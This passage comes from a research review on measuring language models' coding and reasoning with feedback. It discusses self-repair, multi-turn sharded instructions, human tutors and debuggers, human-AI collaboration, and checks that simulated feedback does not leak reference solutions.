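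Counting only programs makes self-repair look better than it is, because the model also uses tokens to write explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with pass@t, which measures the success rate against the number of tokens the model wrote. The overall trends stayed the same.

The weak point was the model's explanation of the fault. When a stronger model explained the fault, the weaker model's repairs beat fresh attempts at every budget. The researchers asked 16 people to comment on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people commenting on each. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these comments and 33.3% with its own. Of 80 comments from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the participants' were clearly inaccurate. Only two of the human comments contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution. But the participants brought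 knowledge that GPT-4's explanations lacked, so the experiment shows the value of better information at least as much as GPT-4's skill at using it.

### Eight more tries with and without test results

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, combined fresh attempts and a placebo in one experiment. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python problems. After a failure, each model got up to eight more tries under one of four conditions:

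- the original problem alone
- the failed program and a notice that it was wrong
- the failed program and the test output, including the failing input and the expected result
- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the fault before rewriting

The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model size | One attempt | Fresh attempts | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
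|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output appears to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with one attempt, but the model did 6.1 points worse with test output than with fresh attempts. It did exactly as well with the failure notice as with test output, so the content of the feedback added nothing for this model. At the larger sizes, test output beat the notice by 2.6 and 0.8 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

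Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program makes small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. Between 33% and 68% of the retries that followed a failed program were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh attempts. The loss was greatest for weak models, whose first programs were worst. DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters solved 20.1% of the problems at first, and seeing its own program lowered its score by 13.8 points. For the largest Qwen model, which started at 70.9%, the drop was 1.9 points.

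These models are very small by 2026 standards. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested larger ones on HumanEval, comparing up to four rounds of repair with five fresh attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four models, did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% both ways, while Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) did better with repair. This fits Verma's finding that a better first program makes a better starting point. But the lead for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems, and the models' output was randomized for fresh attempts but not for repairs.

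Arimbur also concludes that repair uses fewer tokens than fresh attempts, with 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison seems unfair because repair stopped at the first success, while fresh attempts apparently did not. Fresh attempts used between 219,000 and 255,000 tokens with each of the four models, which suggests that each model wrote five programs for every problem, including problems it had already solved. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, Llama 3.3 70B would have needed roughly 80,000 tokens or fewer. In Verma's experiment, where every condition stopped at the first success, fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every size.

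There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Arimbur switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and left Google's Gemini models out of the comparison with fresh attempts because of the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the repair rounds and gained the most of the seven models Arimbur tested, rising from 73.2% to 90.2%. Its first score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from extracting the program, so some of its repairs may have corrected the format of the answer rather than the code.

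Reasoning models also make it harder to match token budgets. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 162,000 tokens in prompts and visible answers, but about 994,000 including its hidden reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the count rises from 121,000 to 489,000. Matching only visible tokens could therefore give one side of a comparison several times as much computation as the other.

Researchers can also look for skill at using feedback by holding the attempts and the information fixed and changing the model's training. *MURPHY* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a failed program if its test output led to a later success. With the same repair loop and number of turns, models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters trained this way scored up to six points higher than those trained with earlier methods for learning from test output. The final score also depends on the quality of the first draft,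 so some of the gain may not come from better use of feedback.

### Yes-or-no questions to a judge

Models can also choose what information to ask for. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model works on a hard mathematics problem and may ask a judge whether an intermediate claim is true. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, has the reference solution and may reply only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". Each question or final answer uses one of the model's 20 turns. The judge marks final answers correct or incorrect, and the model can continue after a wrong one. Mathematicians chose the 52 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

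Yue and colleagues compared this with independent attempts that used roughly the same number of tokens. For each model, they measured the average number of tokens in a conversation and in one complete attempt, then chose k, the number of attempts whose total length was closest to that of a conversation. For example, a conversation with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3,750 tokens and an attempt averaged 687. Five attempts used 3,433 tokens and six used 4,119, so k was 5.

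| Model | Tokens per conversation | Tokens per attempt | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 279 | 209 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,750 | 687 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 479 | 244 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,430 | 1,702 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6,608 | 1,741 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 15,803 | 1,992 | 8 |

With the judge, Grok solved 76.9% of the problems, GPT-5 mini 73.1%, DeepSeek 48.1%, Qwen 46.2% and Kimi 34.6%. Pass@k was roughly 20% to 50% lower across the models. Yue and colleagues conclude that testing with repeated attempts can underestimate a model's practical ability at a fixed budget.

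The judge's answers give the model information that independent attempts lack, and one published conversation shows how much this can matter. The problem starts with a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k, where n is odd. Each day, a player removes two numbers x and y and adds x + y and −x − y. The task is to count the starting lists that can't become all zeros in n days. The model proposed several rules, and the judge rejected four of them. The model then asked whether a list can reach all zeros exactly when it contains zero or a pair of opposite numbers, and the judge said yes. On the next turn, the model counted the lists with neither and got the right answer. It had confirmed the rule by guessing and asking, without the careful argument that the reference solution needs to prove it.

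The model can also submit several final answers. Grok's single independent attempt was compared with a conversation in which it could, in principle, have submitted 20 answers and learned each time whether it was right. The choice of judge also changed the scores. DeepSeek's ranged from 34.6% to 48.1% across judges, although the stronger models stayed ahead.

The token counts raise a further doubt because they seem to leave out hidden reasoning, though Yue and colleagues don't say whether they do. Grok's average of 209 tokens is about a paragraph, which is very short for a full attempt at one of these problems. Successful conversations typically took eight or nine turns, so 279 tokens is about 30 per turn, enough for little more than a question. GPT-5 mini's counts are almost as low, even though it is a reasoning model.

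If so, k is probably too small for these models, because a model that reasons before every turn does so eight or nine times in a conversation but only once in an independent attempt. If Grok used 2,000 hidden tokens each time, a nine-turn conversation would use about 18,300 tokens and an attempt about 2,200, so the matching k would be 8 instead of 1. The comparison is more convincing for Qwen3 Max, whose eight attempts of about 2,000 tokens look like full written solutions. Even there, it shows only that answers from a judge who knows the solution help more than extra tries. To find out whether the model was good at using those answers, researchers could state the confirmed facts at the start of the problem and let it make one attempt, much as OracleLadder does with its roadmaps.

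### Puzzles that models can't solve without asking

Yue and colleagues also tested the models on 46 situation puzzles, which are short, strange stories that the player must explain by asking yes-or-no questions. In one, a child knocks a man over outside a primary school and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the child asked which class he was in, and the man, nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

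No model solved any puzzle when it had to answer straight away. With 20 turns, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3 Max 4.3%. The zeros are unsurprising and don't measure reasoning, because the researchers chose puzzles whose stories don't give enough information to determine the answer. The models could also make several guesses when they were allowed to ask questions, but only one when they weren't. A control with 20 guesses and no questions would show how much the questions contributed.

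The limit on turns affected strong models more than weak ones. Gemini solved 17.4% of the puzzles with five turns and 30.4% with 20, and DeepSeek rose from 4.3% to 15.2%. Kimi and Qwen scored low at every limit, and sometimes did worse with more turns. More turns therefore help only a model that can use the answers to ask better questions. The sample is small, and Gemini's gain between five and 20 turns was six puzzles.

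Questions helped much less on a task where the models could make a reasonable attempt without them. The models had to write a web page to match a hidden screenshot, given a short, incomplete description. After 20 rounds of revisions and yes-or-no questions, Grok's score rose from 53.2 to 57.1 and Kimi's from 48.9 to 49.0.

### The same information in one message or several

The controls so far test whether a conversation helps more than extra attempts do. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, held the information fixed instead. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one instruction, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard is a vague question about when Jay will be ready, and later shards add his speed,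 his target and the melting.

Each model received the information in three ways. In the full condition, it got the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it got all the shards at once as a list, which shows whether the rewording lowered performance. In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. If a model answered the snowball question before the user mentioned melting, it would say three hours. It would then have to account for the eight snowballs that melt each hour and change its answer to five.

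Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition. With the shards concatenated, models kept 95.1% of their full-condition score, so rewording explains little of the loss. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Laban and colleagues gave partial credit on the last two tasks, where perfect scores are rare.

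| Task | Full instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The sharded condition even gave the models an advantage, because they could answer after every shard and any correct answer counted. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models.

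### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues split the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the sharded condition, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, the best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

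The split depends on how the researchers define aptitude. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, scored 100 and 0. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has aptitude 100 and unreliability 0. If it succeeds in only four sharded runs, its average falls to 40 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. On these tasks, aptitude mostly measures whether a model can succeed in at least a couple of runs out of ten, much like pass@k. The result shows that most models could still solve the tasks in a sharded conversation, but did so far less often.

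With both GPT-4o and the simulated user at the least random setting, the gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points. Splitting the instruction into only two shards was also enough to cause the loss in performance.

The most informative experiment added a final message that repeated all the shards. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks with the full instruction, 90.9 with all the shards at once and 59.1 in sharded conversations. The final message raised the sharded score to 76.6. The model then had the same information as when it received all the shards at once, but it still scored about 14 points lower, so the earlier turns must have hurt its performance. Laban and colleagues found that models answer too soon, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers.

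### Newer models still lose points

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss of accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same design on five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on average, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok scored highest with full instructions, but Luna lost the least, so a high one-attempt score doesn't guarantee a small loss when the details arrive gradually.

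Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replayed each sharded conversation, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on Python functions, where the earlier drafts presumably contained useful code. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 wrong answers became right and 195 of 1,329 right answers became wrong. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since repeated runs didn't always give the same result.

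*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models' performance dropped by at least 31% when the information came over several turns, and that further training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. The models evidently could do the tasks but did not consistently combine information from different turns into one answer.

The loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separately measured the effects of rewording questions and of spreading them over several turns, using questions that a model answers by searching documents. Without search, scores were 1.5 points lower when the shards were spread over turns than when they were given together. With search, the model could search again at each turn, which recovered part of the loss that rewording had caused with some search tools.

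### Requests that change along the way

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, studied conversations closer to ordinary programming. They started with 792 coding tasks that have tests for correctness and security flaws, and used GPT-4o to turn each task into three conversations of three turns. In an expansion, the user asks for more functions at each turn. In an edit, the user changes an earlier request, and in a refactoring, the user asks the model to reorganize its code. They ran the same tests on the final program in the single-turn and three-turn versions. For 93.1% of the conversations, at least two of three security experts agreed that the conversation contained everything the tests required. The researchers rewrote the rest.

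GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code for 51.4% of the single-turn tasks and 39.7% of the three-turn ones. Across the leading models, scores were 20% to 27% lower on the three-turn tasks. Among those tasks, GPT-5 scored 34.9% on expansions, 40.0% on edits and 44.3% on refactorings. Refactoring was probably easiest because the first message already describes most of what the program must do.

GPT-5 still scored lower on three-turn tasks than on single-turn tasks when it used coding agents, which are programs that let a model edit files and try out its code. Its score fell from 53.0% on single-turn tasks to 35.8% on three-turn tasks with Aider, from 52.5% to 34.2% with OpenHands, and from 50.1% to 36.2% with OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark runs its hidden tests only after the last turn, so GPT-5 did not receive their results as feedback.

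This is a looser control than the one Laban and colleagues used, because the three-turn versions add intermediate work. The prompts in these versions are about twice as long as the originals, and the user may ask for something and then withdraw it. Rawal and colleagues report that conversation length alone doesn't explain the loss. But part of the loss may come from the extra requests rather than from receiving the same request in pieces.

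Comparisons between different requests are even harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request of a conversation and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The later requests differ from the opening ones, and the judge could not see some of the evidence from earlier turns. *ToolTurns* therefore cautions that its design does not isolate how much scores fall because later requests depend on the conversation.

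### When a one-attempt score understates a model

A one-attempt score understates a model's ability if the model can already solve more problems under reasonable conditions. A higher score after feedback is not enough to show this, because a commentator who knows the solution can supply the missing part. Comparing the score with independent attempts (pass@k) gives stronger evidence, but its meaning depends on where the feedback came from. When a judge reads from the solution, as in the mathematics problems, a lead over pass@k shows that the judge's answers helped, but not that the model could have solved the problems without them.

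The best case for testing with feedback comes from self-repair that uses only test output, provided that the user would have the same tests. If repair beats fresh attempts on an equal budget, the model can use evidence about its own mistakes, which a single attempt gives it no chance to do. On current evidence, repair does modestly better than fresh attempts for capable models and worse for small ones. In these experiments, the test output also came from the tests that decided the score. Repairing with a few public tests and scoring on separate hidden ones would avoid that problem.

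Pass@k can also justify the statement for a user who can easily check answers. Verma's smallest model solved 56.6% of its problems in one attempt and 74.9% with up to eight more attempts, without any feedback.

The one-attempt score overstates how well a model does for a user who explains a task bit by bit. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time when it had the whole request and 46.0% when the same request arrived in pieces.

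## Studies in which people give the feedback

Language models wrote most of the comments in the experiments described so far. The self-repair study was an exception: GPT-4 fixed its programs more often with comments from 16 people than with its own explanations. Other researchers have asked people to debug a model's programs over several rounds, to tutor a model under strict rules about hints, or to work on tasks alongside a model. These experiments are small because feedback from skilled people is slow and expensive to collect.

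### Students debugging GPT-4 Turbo's programs

ELABORATION's main results come from simulated programmers, but Yang and colleagues also paid five graduate students in computer science to give feedback. GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs for 300 unseen problems, 100 at each level of difficulty. It first tried to repair them using compiler output and comments from o1-mini, a process the researchers call automatic debugging. The students then commented on the programs that still failed. They could describe errors and suggest repairs in writing but could not edit the code. A session ended when the program passed all the tests or after ten rounds.

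The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each point.

| Problems | First program | After automatic debugging | After the students' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66 | 73 | 92 |
| Middle | 27 | 33 | 65 |
| Hard | 6 | 8 | 29 |
| Overall | 33 | 38 | 62 |

Automatic debugging led to 15 more solved problems, and the students' comments led to another 72. With five independent attempts per problem, GPT-4 Turbo solved 37.2% of all the unseen problems in ELABORATION, about the same as after automatic debugging. Extra tries could therefore account for the gain from debugging, but they are very unlikely to account for the gain from the students' comments.

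At least two reviewers for each problem then marked the real errors in the programs. Yang and colleagues used these marks to score how well o1-mini and the students found errors. Precision is the share of reported errors that were real, and recall is the share of real errors that were reported. o1-mini had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.40, so about three in four of the errors it reported did not exist, and it missed more than half of the real ones. The students had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.71. On hard problems, precision was 0.14 for o1-mini and 0.72 for the students.

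GPT-4 Turbo fixed 75% of the errors that o1-mini correctly identified and 87% of those that the students correctly identified. Most of the students' advantage came from finding more errors, since their recall was almost twice o1-mini's.

The reviewers were also five graduate students in computer science, and Yang and colleagues do not say whether they were the same five people. If they were, the high precision partly measures the students' agreement with themselves.

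### Which errors people helped to fix

Yang and colleagues sorted the errors into syntactic errors, such as a missing import or an undeclared variable, and six kinds of semantic errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing. The table shows the number of errors in all 300 programs.

| Error | First program | After automatic debugging | After the students' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (all kinds) | 33 | 10 | 1 |
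| Missing steps | 142 | 99 | 55 |
| Logic far from what the problem needs | 87 | 33 | 12 |
| Wrong condition or loop | 58 | 46 | 30 |
| Wrong calculation or comparison | 23 | 25 | 4 |
| Wrong variable or function | 17 | 16 | 3 |
| Too slow or too much memory | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 383 | 249 | 124 |

Automatic debugging removed most of the syntactic errors and about a third of the semantic ones. The students removed about half of the remaining semantic errors. They were most successful with wrong variables and wrong calculations, which a careful reader can point out in a sentence. They made almost no difference to programs that were too slow, probably because these often need a new algorithm. Yang and colleagues found that slow programs and faulty conditions or loops made up most of the errors GPT-4 Turbo could not fix even with accurate feedback. They suggest that people may need to edit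 such code directly.

These counts also show that some of the students' gain came from finishing programs that automatic debugging had partly repaired. Automatic debugging removed 134 errors but solved only 15 more problems, while the students removed 125 errors and solved 72 more. The 201 programs that failed at first had 383 errors, nearly two each, so fixing one error often left a program failing. By the time the students started, the failing programs had about 1.3 errors each. The experiment did not include a group that started from the original programs.

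### Why debugging feedback looked useless from a simulator

In ELABORATION's four-stage test, simulated feedback on debugging helped little, and Yang and colleagues took this as a reason to give feedback earlier. The students' results, however, suggest that debugging feedback can be very valuable. The simulator was poor at finding faults, which explains part of the difference, since a model that receives three false reports for each true one may use its revisions to change code that was already correct.

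Timing explains another part, because in the four-stage test the simulator had already commented on the plan and the code before debugging began. In the experiment with students, GPT-4 Turbo apparently wrote its programs without help, since its starting score of 33% matches its unaided score of 32.8% on unseen problems. The students could therefore correct planning and coding errors during debugging, and the resulting improvement counts as a gain from debugging.

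The guidelines also gave the students every test case, and they could use any other resource, including the internet and ELABORATION's reference solutions. Yang and colleagues wanted to imitate realistic debugging, but this access makes it hard to tell how much of the students' success came from their own skill.

One published session shows how far their comments could go. The task, from AtCoder, is to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to N that obey a list of rules. Under each rule, the largest number in a given stretch of positions must not be at a specified position in that stretch. For example, if there are three numbers and the middle one must not be the largest, four of the six orderings are allowed.

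GPT-4 Turbo's first program used the wrong method. o1-mini advised it to subtract 1 from the positions as it read them and to run its loops backwards, but the program already did both. The student instead described a new method in a comment under the heading of control flow errors. This method chooses where the largest number in a stretch goes, skips the positions that a rule forbids, and multiplies the counts for the two parts on either side by the number of ways to share out the remaining numbers. The comment gave each loop and the exact formula. A second comment gave the loops that record the forbidden positions, and GPT-4 Turbo's final program follows both comments closely. This was text feedback because the student didn't edit the program, but it would break PAIR-BENCH's rules, which ban pseudocode even in the most specific hints.

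Yang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the coding stage, where the simulator did have the reference solutions. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 60 unseen problems, 20 at each level, and five master's students added their comments to those of the simulated teacher.

| Problems | Model alone | With the simulated teacher | With the teacher and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 6 | 8 |
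| Hard | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total solved | 20 | 25 | 29 |

The students' help added four solved problems out of 60, far less than it added in debugging. Yang and colleagues explain that the teacher had already read a correct solution and offered the right approach, which left the students little to add. This is plausible, and it supports the view that much of the students' advantage in debugging came from information. But a gain this small could be partly luck.

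Both experiments used one model and five commentators, so one unusually good or bad commentator could have noticeably changed the results. Conversations in the debugging records averaged 3.4 turns on easy problems, 5.1 on medium ones and 6.9 on hard ones, so the students had to put in the most effort where the model still failed most often. Researchers could separate the effect of skill from that of information by giving the simulator and the people the same programs, test cases and access to solutions.

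### Tutors who could give only hints

Two studies limited what people could reveal in their feedback. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students with bronze, silver, gold and platinum tiers. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in one attempt and GPT-3.5 solved 0.59%. With the best method the researchers tried, GPT-4 solved 20.2% by consulting solutions to similar problems and revising its program using sample test results.

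They then chose 15 problems that neither model had solved with any method and asked people to tutor the models. Thirteen of the problems were bronze, the easiest tier, which makes up only 40% of the benchmark. One was silver and one was gold.

The tutors had the solutions, but the rules allowed only three kinds of help:

- mention general concepts or data structures that might be useful
- work through a sample input and output with the model
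- say briefly, in general terms, where the program went wrong

The tutors could not name the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines, or explain the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it. A session ended after the model had written five programs, and the tutor could run only one of them against the tests. Each problem allowed three attempts.

GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems with a tutor and GPT-3.5 solved none, a difference far too large to be chance. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 kept proposing fixes unrelated to the hint, while GPT-4 often found the right approach after learning only that its current one was wrong. On a problem called "Hungry Cow", telling GPT-4 not to use a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest or largest item, was enough.

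Some of the published hints were more specific. On "Photoshoot", the tutor asked whether the program could use the order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly, which comes close to naming the central idea. In "The Lost Cow", a farmer at position x walks to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4, and so on until he finds the cow. From position 3, he should go to 4, 1 and 7. GPT-4 measured each step from the farmer's current position and sent him to 4, 2 and 6. After the tutor told it to measure the steps from the original position, it wrote a correct program. The rules forbid tutors to explain a misunderstanding, as this one did, although Shi and colleagues checked the conversations for violations.

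The tutors also helped by deciding which program to submit. Because they knew the solution, they could read each program and hold back the wrong ones. A model could write up to five programs in each of three attempts, 15 in total, and have only the three most promising ones tested. The researchers intended the single test run to resemble a one-attempt score, but the score also reflects the tutor's judgment.

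Shi and colleagues conclude that a solve rate may not capture a model's full abilities. Both models scored zero on these 15 problems without a tutor, which hid a large difference between them. However, GPT-4 already had a clear lead on the full benchmark, so the hints did not change the ranking.

### A repeat with harder problems and o1

Hosain and Morol (2025) used nearly the same rules on problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. Their paper, *Can Multi-turn Self-refined Single Agent LMs with Retrieval Solve Hard Coding Problems?*, appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' student research workshop. OpenAI's o1 solved 19.1% of the benchmark's 254 problems in one attempt and 42.2% with the best method. The researchers selected 18 problems that GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 had all failed with every method. The tutors had Codeforces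 ratings above 2,500, which few contestants reach, and each session ended after three programs.

With a tutor, o1 solved 17 of the 18 problems, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o solved none. In one attempt on the full benchmark, o1 scored 19.1% and GPT-4o scored 14.2%, so here the hints separated two models with fairly similar scores.

In one printed conversation, the tutor revealed very little about the solution. The program had to determine whether exactly one arrangement of two-cell tiles covers the damaged cells of a floor two cells wide. o1's first program was wrong. The tutor told it that the code had several bugs and asked it to work through a sample case. In this sample, one damaged cell in the bottom row has undamaged cells on both sides, so a tile must cover it together with the cell above. That leaves five damaged cells on each side, and two-cell tiles cannot cover an odd number of cells.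 o1 correctly concluded that no arrangement exists. The tutor confirmed this and asked for a new program, which passed.

GPT-4 solved 13 of 15 problems in the earlier study and none of 18 in this one. Hosain and Morol used an older version of GPT-4, harder problems and fewer programs per session, and any of these could explain the difference. A model's ability to use hints depends on the problem, because a hint such as "this is the wrong algorithm" helps only if the model can think of a better one. GPT-4 could often do so for bronze problems but not for university contest problems.

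Neither study ran the same sessions without hints. The methods that had failed on the selected problems included several rounds of self-correction, so more tries alone are unlikely to have solved nearly all of them. A fixed script of hints would also have made the comparison between models fairer, because a tutor in a free conversation may give better hints to a model that responds well. Hosain and Morol acknowledge that their solve rate depends heavily on the strength of the tutor.

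It would now be hard to find tutors who are clearly stronger than the best systems on contest problems. The NVIDIA system that outscored every human contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad used methods adapted to that contest, but Ficek and colleagues later ran their general method five times on the same problems. The general method averaged 521.72 points, and its worst run scored 495.0, about three points below the top human score.

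### People and models sharing the work

Tutoring tests whether a model can follow advice, but programmers who use a model at work also write and edit code themselves. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared people working alone, models working alone and people working with a model. Its 45 participants were students and recent graduates in computing who regularly used coding assistants. Each completed four tasks, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that can write and run code. The order of the conditions varied, and each task had a 60-minute limit.

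The researchers designed the tasks to require both a person and a model. They used incomplete requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business-specific rules to make the tasks hard for models, and repetitive work and unfamiliar libraries to make them slow for people. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its test versions and every other leading model solved at most 10%.

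The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the program passed every test. For the model-alone results, Copilot ran Claude Sonnet 4 without human input on 450 tasks built from the same templates.

| Difficulty | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
| Hard | 6.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Overall | 18.9 | 0.7 | 31.1 |

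People with a model passed 28 of 90 tasks, compared with 17 of 90 for people alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). People with a model also beat the model alone by a wide margin, but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had removed the tasks that models could solve, so the comparison with people alone is more informative.

Almost none of the programs Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alone met all the requirements, but they passed 30.1% of the individual tests, close to the 33.5% for people alone. In these runs, a researcher fixed procedural failures but did not help with the logic. A person and the model working together passed 50.3%.

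Luo and colleagues write that the pairs' performance stayed stable as the tasks got harder, but the pairs' pass rate fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. Adding the model helped more on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones, though each figure for people is based on only 30 attempts, and the gain on the hard tasks was five programs.

The model also helped the participants, 51% of whom said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it suggested, such as another algorithm or library. Because participants could also write code, the experiment can't show how much their feedback to the model contributed. The researchers add that whether a task needs a person depends on the models available at the time. They tested the models that Copilot supported in July 2025, and a stronger model might solve some of the same tasks alone.

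*Can AI Assist in Olympiad Coding?* (Ren, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment, which measured coding time. A competitor coded three problems from the USA Computing Olympiad alone and, for three from another contest, described the algorithm and had language models write the code. The average time was 24% lower with the models, but the whole difference came from one slow problem in the unaided set. On the other two pairs of problems, the unaided coding was faster in total. With only six problems, this is very weak evidence.

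*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data science competition held in October 2025. Twenty-nine teams submitted entries over ten days and could use any AI tools they liked. The 17 challenges, in six fields, involved making predictions from business and medical data. The researchers later ran AI systems without human help and ranked them alongside the teams. The best, an agent called MorphMind that used Claude Opus 4.7, came ninth. Claude Code with the same model came tenth, and GPT-5.5 came eleventh with a single program per challenge.

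The report concludes that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the competition had no group of people working without AI. The teams also had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, while the agents had ten minutes. Eight teams beat every AI system. MorphMind outscored the other 21 teams, although they were free to use AI. Part of its lead came from teams receiving zero for any challenge they skipped.

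## Checks on simulated feedback

Most benchmarks with feedback simulate the person giving it, mainly to save money. GPT-4o's comments on CodeLlama-7B's programs cost Han and colleagues $215. They estimated that the same comments from people would cost about $14,800, assuming 96 seconds per comment, a figure from MINT, and $35.04 an hour, the average private-sector wage in the United States. That estimate is probably too low, since expert programmers earn more than the average worker.

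In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine language models to get help with a math problem or write a document. A conversation with a person cost $5.33 in tutoring and $6.50 in writing, while one with a simulator cost no more than $0.17. Simulators also behave more consistently than people. When two participants worked on the same math problem with the same model, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time. But checking a simulator can be expensive. The whole study cost about $50,000 for language models and about $10,000 for participants.

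The savings from simulating users are of little use if the simulator reveals the solution. A simulator may have much more or much less information than a real user, or write messages that no user would write. Any of these faults can change a model's score.

### Tests for leaked solutions

The expert commentator in ConvCodeWorld reads the reference solution, so Han and colleagues ran two tests to check whether its comments leaked the solution. The first test counts a comment as a leak if it mentions the "ground truth code", which is what the commentator's instructions call the reference solution. For example, a comment might say that, unlike the ground truth code, the program doesn't handle division by zero.

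The researchers tried three models as the commentator. The table gives the percentage of comments that mentioned the ground truth code and the percentage of problems each model under test solved after one comment and one revision.

| Commentator | Comments with the marker | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4 | 51.1 | 65.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
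| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 64.2 |

Han and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it produced so few of these leaks. They also looked for comments containing a corrected program and found almost none from any of the three.

In the second test, Han and colleagues showed the model under test the reference code itself. GPT-4 then solved 97.9% of the problems, compared with 70.0% after one expert comment. The table gives 67.1% for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of two or three points between commentators mean little. GPT-4o solved 79.7% with the reference code and 68.5% with a comment. Han and colleagues conclude that the gains from expert comments don't come from exposure to the correct code.

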